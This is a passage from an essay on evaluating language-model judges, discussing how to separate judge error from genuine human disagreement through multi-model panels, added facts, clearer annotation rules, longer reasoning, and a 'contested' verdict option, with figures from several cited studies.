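A judge's apparent errors may also be more common where people disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), a judge's yes-or-no ratings scored 0.93 on conversation turns where all five annotators agreed and 0.755 where only a plurality chose the label. Someone who counted every mismatch as noise would blame the judge for some cases that people also disagreed on.

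If a large panel is too expensive, a few people's reasons may help a model estimate how a larger group would divide. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, tested this with questions about whether one sentence follows from another, which 100 people had already labelled. They measured the distance between the model's label distribution and people's, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Without explanations, Mixtral's distance was 0.342, hardly better than the 0.350 from giving every label the same probability. It fell to 0.232 with four experts' explanations and labels, but only to 0.290 with the explanations alone, so much of the improvement came from knowing the labels. Llama 3 started at 0.260 and improved much less. The models' distributions came from token probabilities without reasoning, so these results don't show that repeated votes from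 a reasoning judge would improve as well.

#### Other judges

Disagreement between different models seems to be a better sign of a borderline case than disagreement between runs of one model. Nakamura and colleagues also had 13 models label each text once with the full instructions. In the seven studies with better human agreement, the chance that two randomly drawn model labels differed was 7.5% when the three people agreed on a text and 25.0% when they didn't. In the other seven studies, the figures were 8.5% and 23.9%.

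The models' disagreement also predicted disagreement among a separate group of 165 online workers, who saw the texts on which the models had agreed most and least. The workers' disagreement was 14 percentage points higher on the texts on which the models had agreed least.

Nakamura and colleagues interpret the shared disagreement as a sign of ambiguity in the texts or the rules. That is plausible, but texts that are long, technical or garbled could also cause both people and weaker models to make mistakes. Adding models doesn't rule out this explanation. It would help to check whether the strongest models still disagree, and whether people still do after discussing the text.

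Agreement among judges is weaker evidence that a case is clear, because models with similar training could all approve of the nursing home. Russo and colleagues found that a panel of different models came closer to people's verdicts than any single model did, but on the most evenly divided dilemmas the average gap between the panel and people was still about 30 points.

#### Missing facts and unclear standards

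If a split disappears when we add a fact, the missing fact was probably the cause. In the parcel case, we would write one version in which the neighbour asked for help and one in which she didn't. The judge should approve in nearly every run of one version and almost none of the other. If it still splits on both, something else is causing the split.

Labellers can also lack a clear rule. In one of the 14 studies, three people labelled whether government documents discussed an adversary's domestic politics, and they agreed poorly (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.27). Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. When the same people labelled the same texts again, alpha rose to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed with them better. Two small models did worse, perhaps because the longer rules were harder to apply.

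Much of the original disagreement therefore came from how vague the question was, although the people may have agreed more under the new rules partly because they had written them. A human panel may split because of a vague question rather than a real conflict of values, so an experimenter should clarify the question before calling the case contested.

A clearer rule can also remove disagreement without improving the judgments. If the instructions said that every lie is unacceptable, the judge and the panel would agree about the daughter, but only because they no longer had to weigh the case themselves. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear cases into a category may raise agreement but lower validity.

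#### More reasoning

More careful reasoning should help with the treasurer's accounts, which have a correct total. The question about the daughter has no settled answer, but more careful reasoning may still push the judge to one side. So if a split disappears when a judge reasons longer, we have to check the new verdict against something else before we call the original split noise.

Kamath and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from low to high on 30 items and found no significant change in any model's median rating. This is what we would expect for contested cases, since the items have no verifiable answers. To show that the test can tell contested cases from settled ones, we would also need to run it on settled cases.

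Reasoning can also make a judge less sensitive to human disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek's reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The models predicted what share of people would give a text a certain label, such as hate speech. On texts that strongly divided people, the reasoning models did better in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons.

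The researchers then read the reasoning for 40 texts on which a reasoning model and its counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model focused on the guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the other model considered people's different backgrounds. Training on problems with a single right answer may explain this. However, asking the ordinary models to reason step by step usually improved their predictions, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause.

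#### A verdict of "contested"

The simplest test is to let the judge label a case as contested. Without that option, a judge that detects a real conflict still has to choose a side, so the conflict can show up only as a split vote, if it shows up at all.

Judges don't always use the option well. When Dickerson and colleagues let models express indecision about the two patients, for instance by choosing to flip a coin, the models did so rarely, and less often than people. Xu's judges likewise tended to choose a side when the evidence conflicted. But *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) offered "Unknown/Hard to Say" as an answer, and the most common mismatch for most models was choosing it when an individual annotator had taken a side. A company would therefore have to test the option on its own judge, with some cases that people find clear and some that divide them.

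A label like "Hard to Say" also mixes several causes. A judge could choose it because people disagree, because a fact is missing or because it can't do the calculation. Separate options for "contested" and "not enough information" would be more useful, if the judge can tell them apart.

Another approach is to ask the judge what share of people would find the conduct acceptable. Ni and colleagues compared this with counting ten sampled answers. The stated shares tracked human disagreement better in 95% of 120 matched comparisons. But the comparison put sampling at a disadvantage, because the sampled prompt asked for the *most likely* human label. Even a model that correctly estimated a 60–40 split should have given the majority's label in all ten runs. The result is therefore weak evidence about judges that give their own verdicts. The stated shares also tracked human disagreement only weakly,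 with average correlations of about 0.1 to 0.4, depending on the dataset.

The same example shows why calibration can't replace a prediction of how people divide. If 60% of people find the daughter's conduct acceptable, a judge can correctly be 100% confident that most people approve. But anyone who read that confidence as the share of people who approve would overlook the other 40%.

For cases that remain contested, Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range that allows for either label on each. Suppose a judge finds 60 of 100 acts acceptable, and human reviewers identify 15 of the 100 as contested, including nine that the judge accepted. The share of acceptable acts is then between 51%, if none of the contested acts are acceptable, and 66%, if all of them are. This assumes that the judge is right about the other 85. The range will be too narrow if the reviewers miss contested cases.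 If they looked only at split votes, for example, they would miss the man who broke his promise to his mother.
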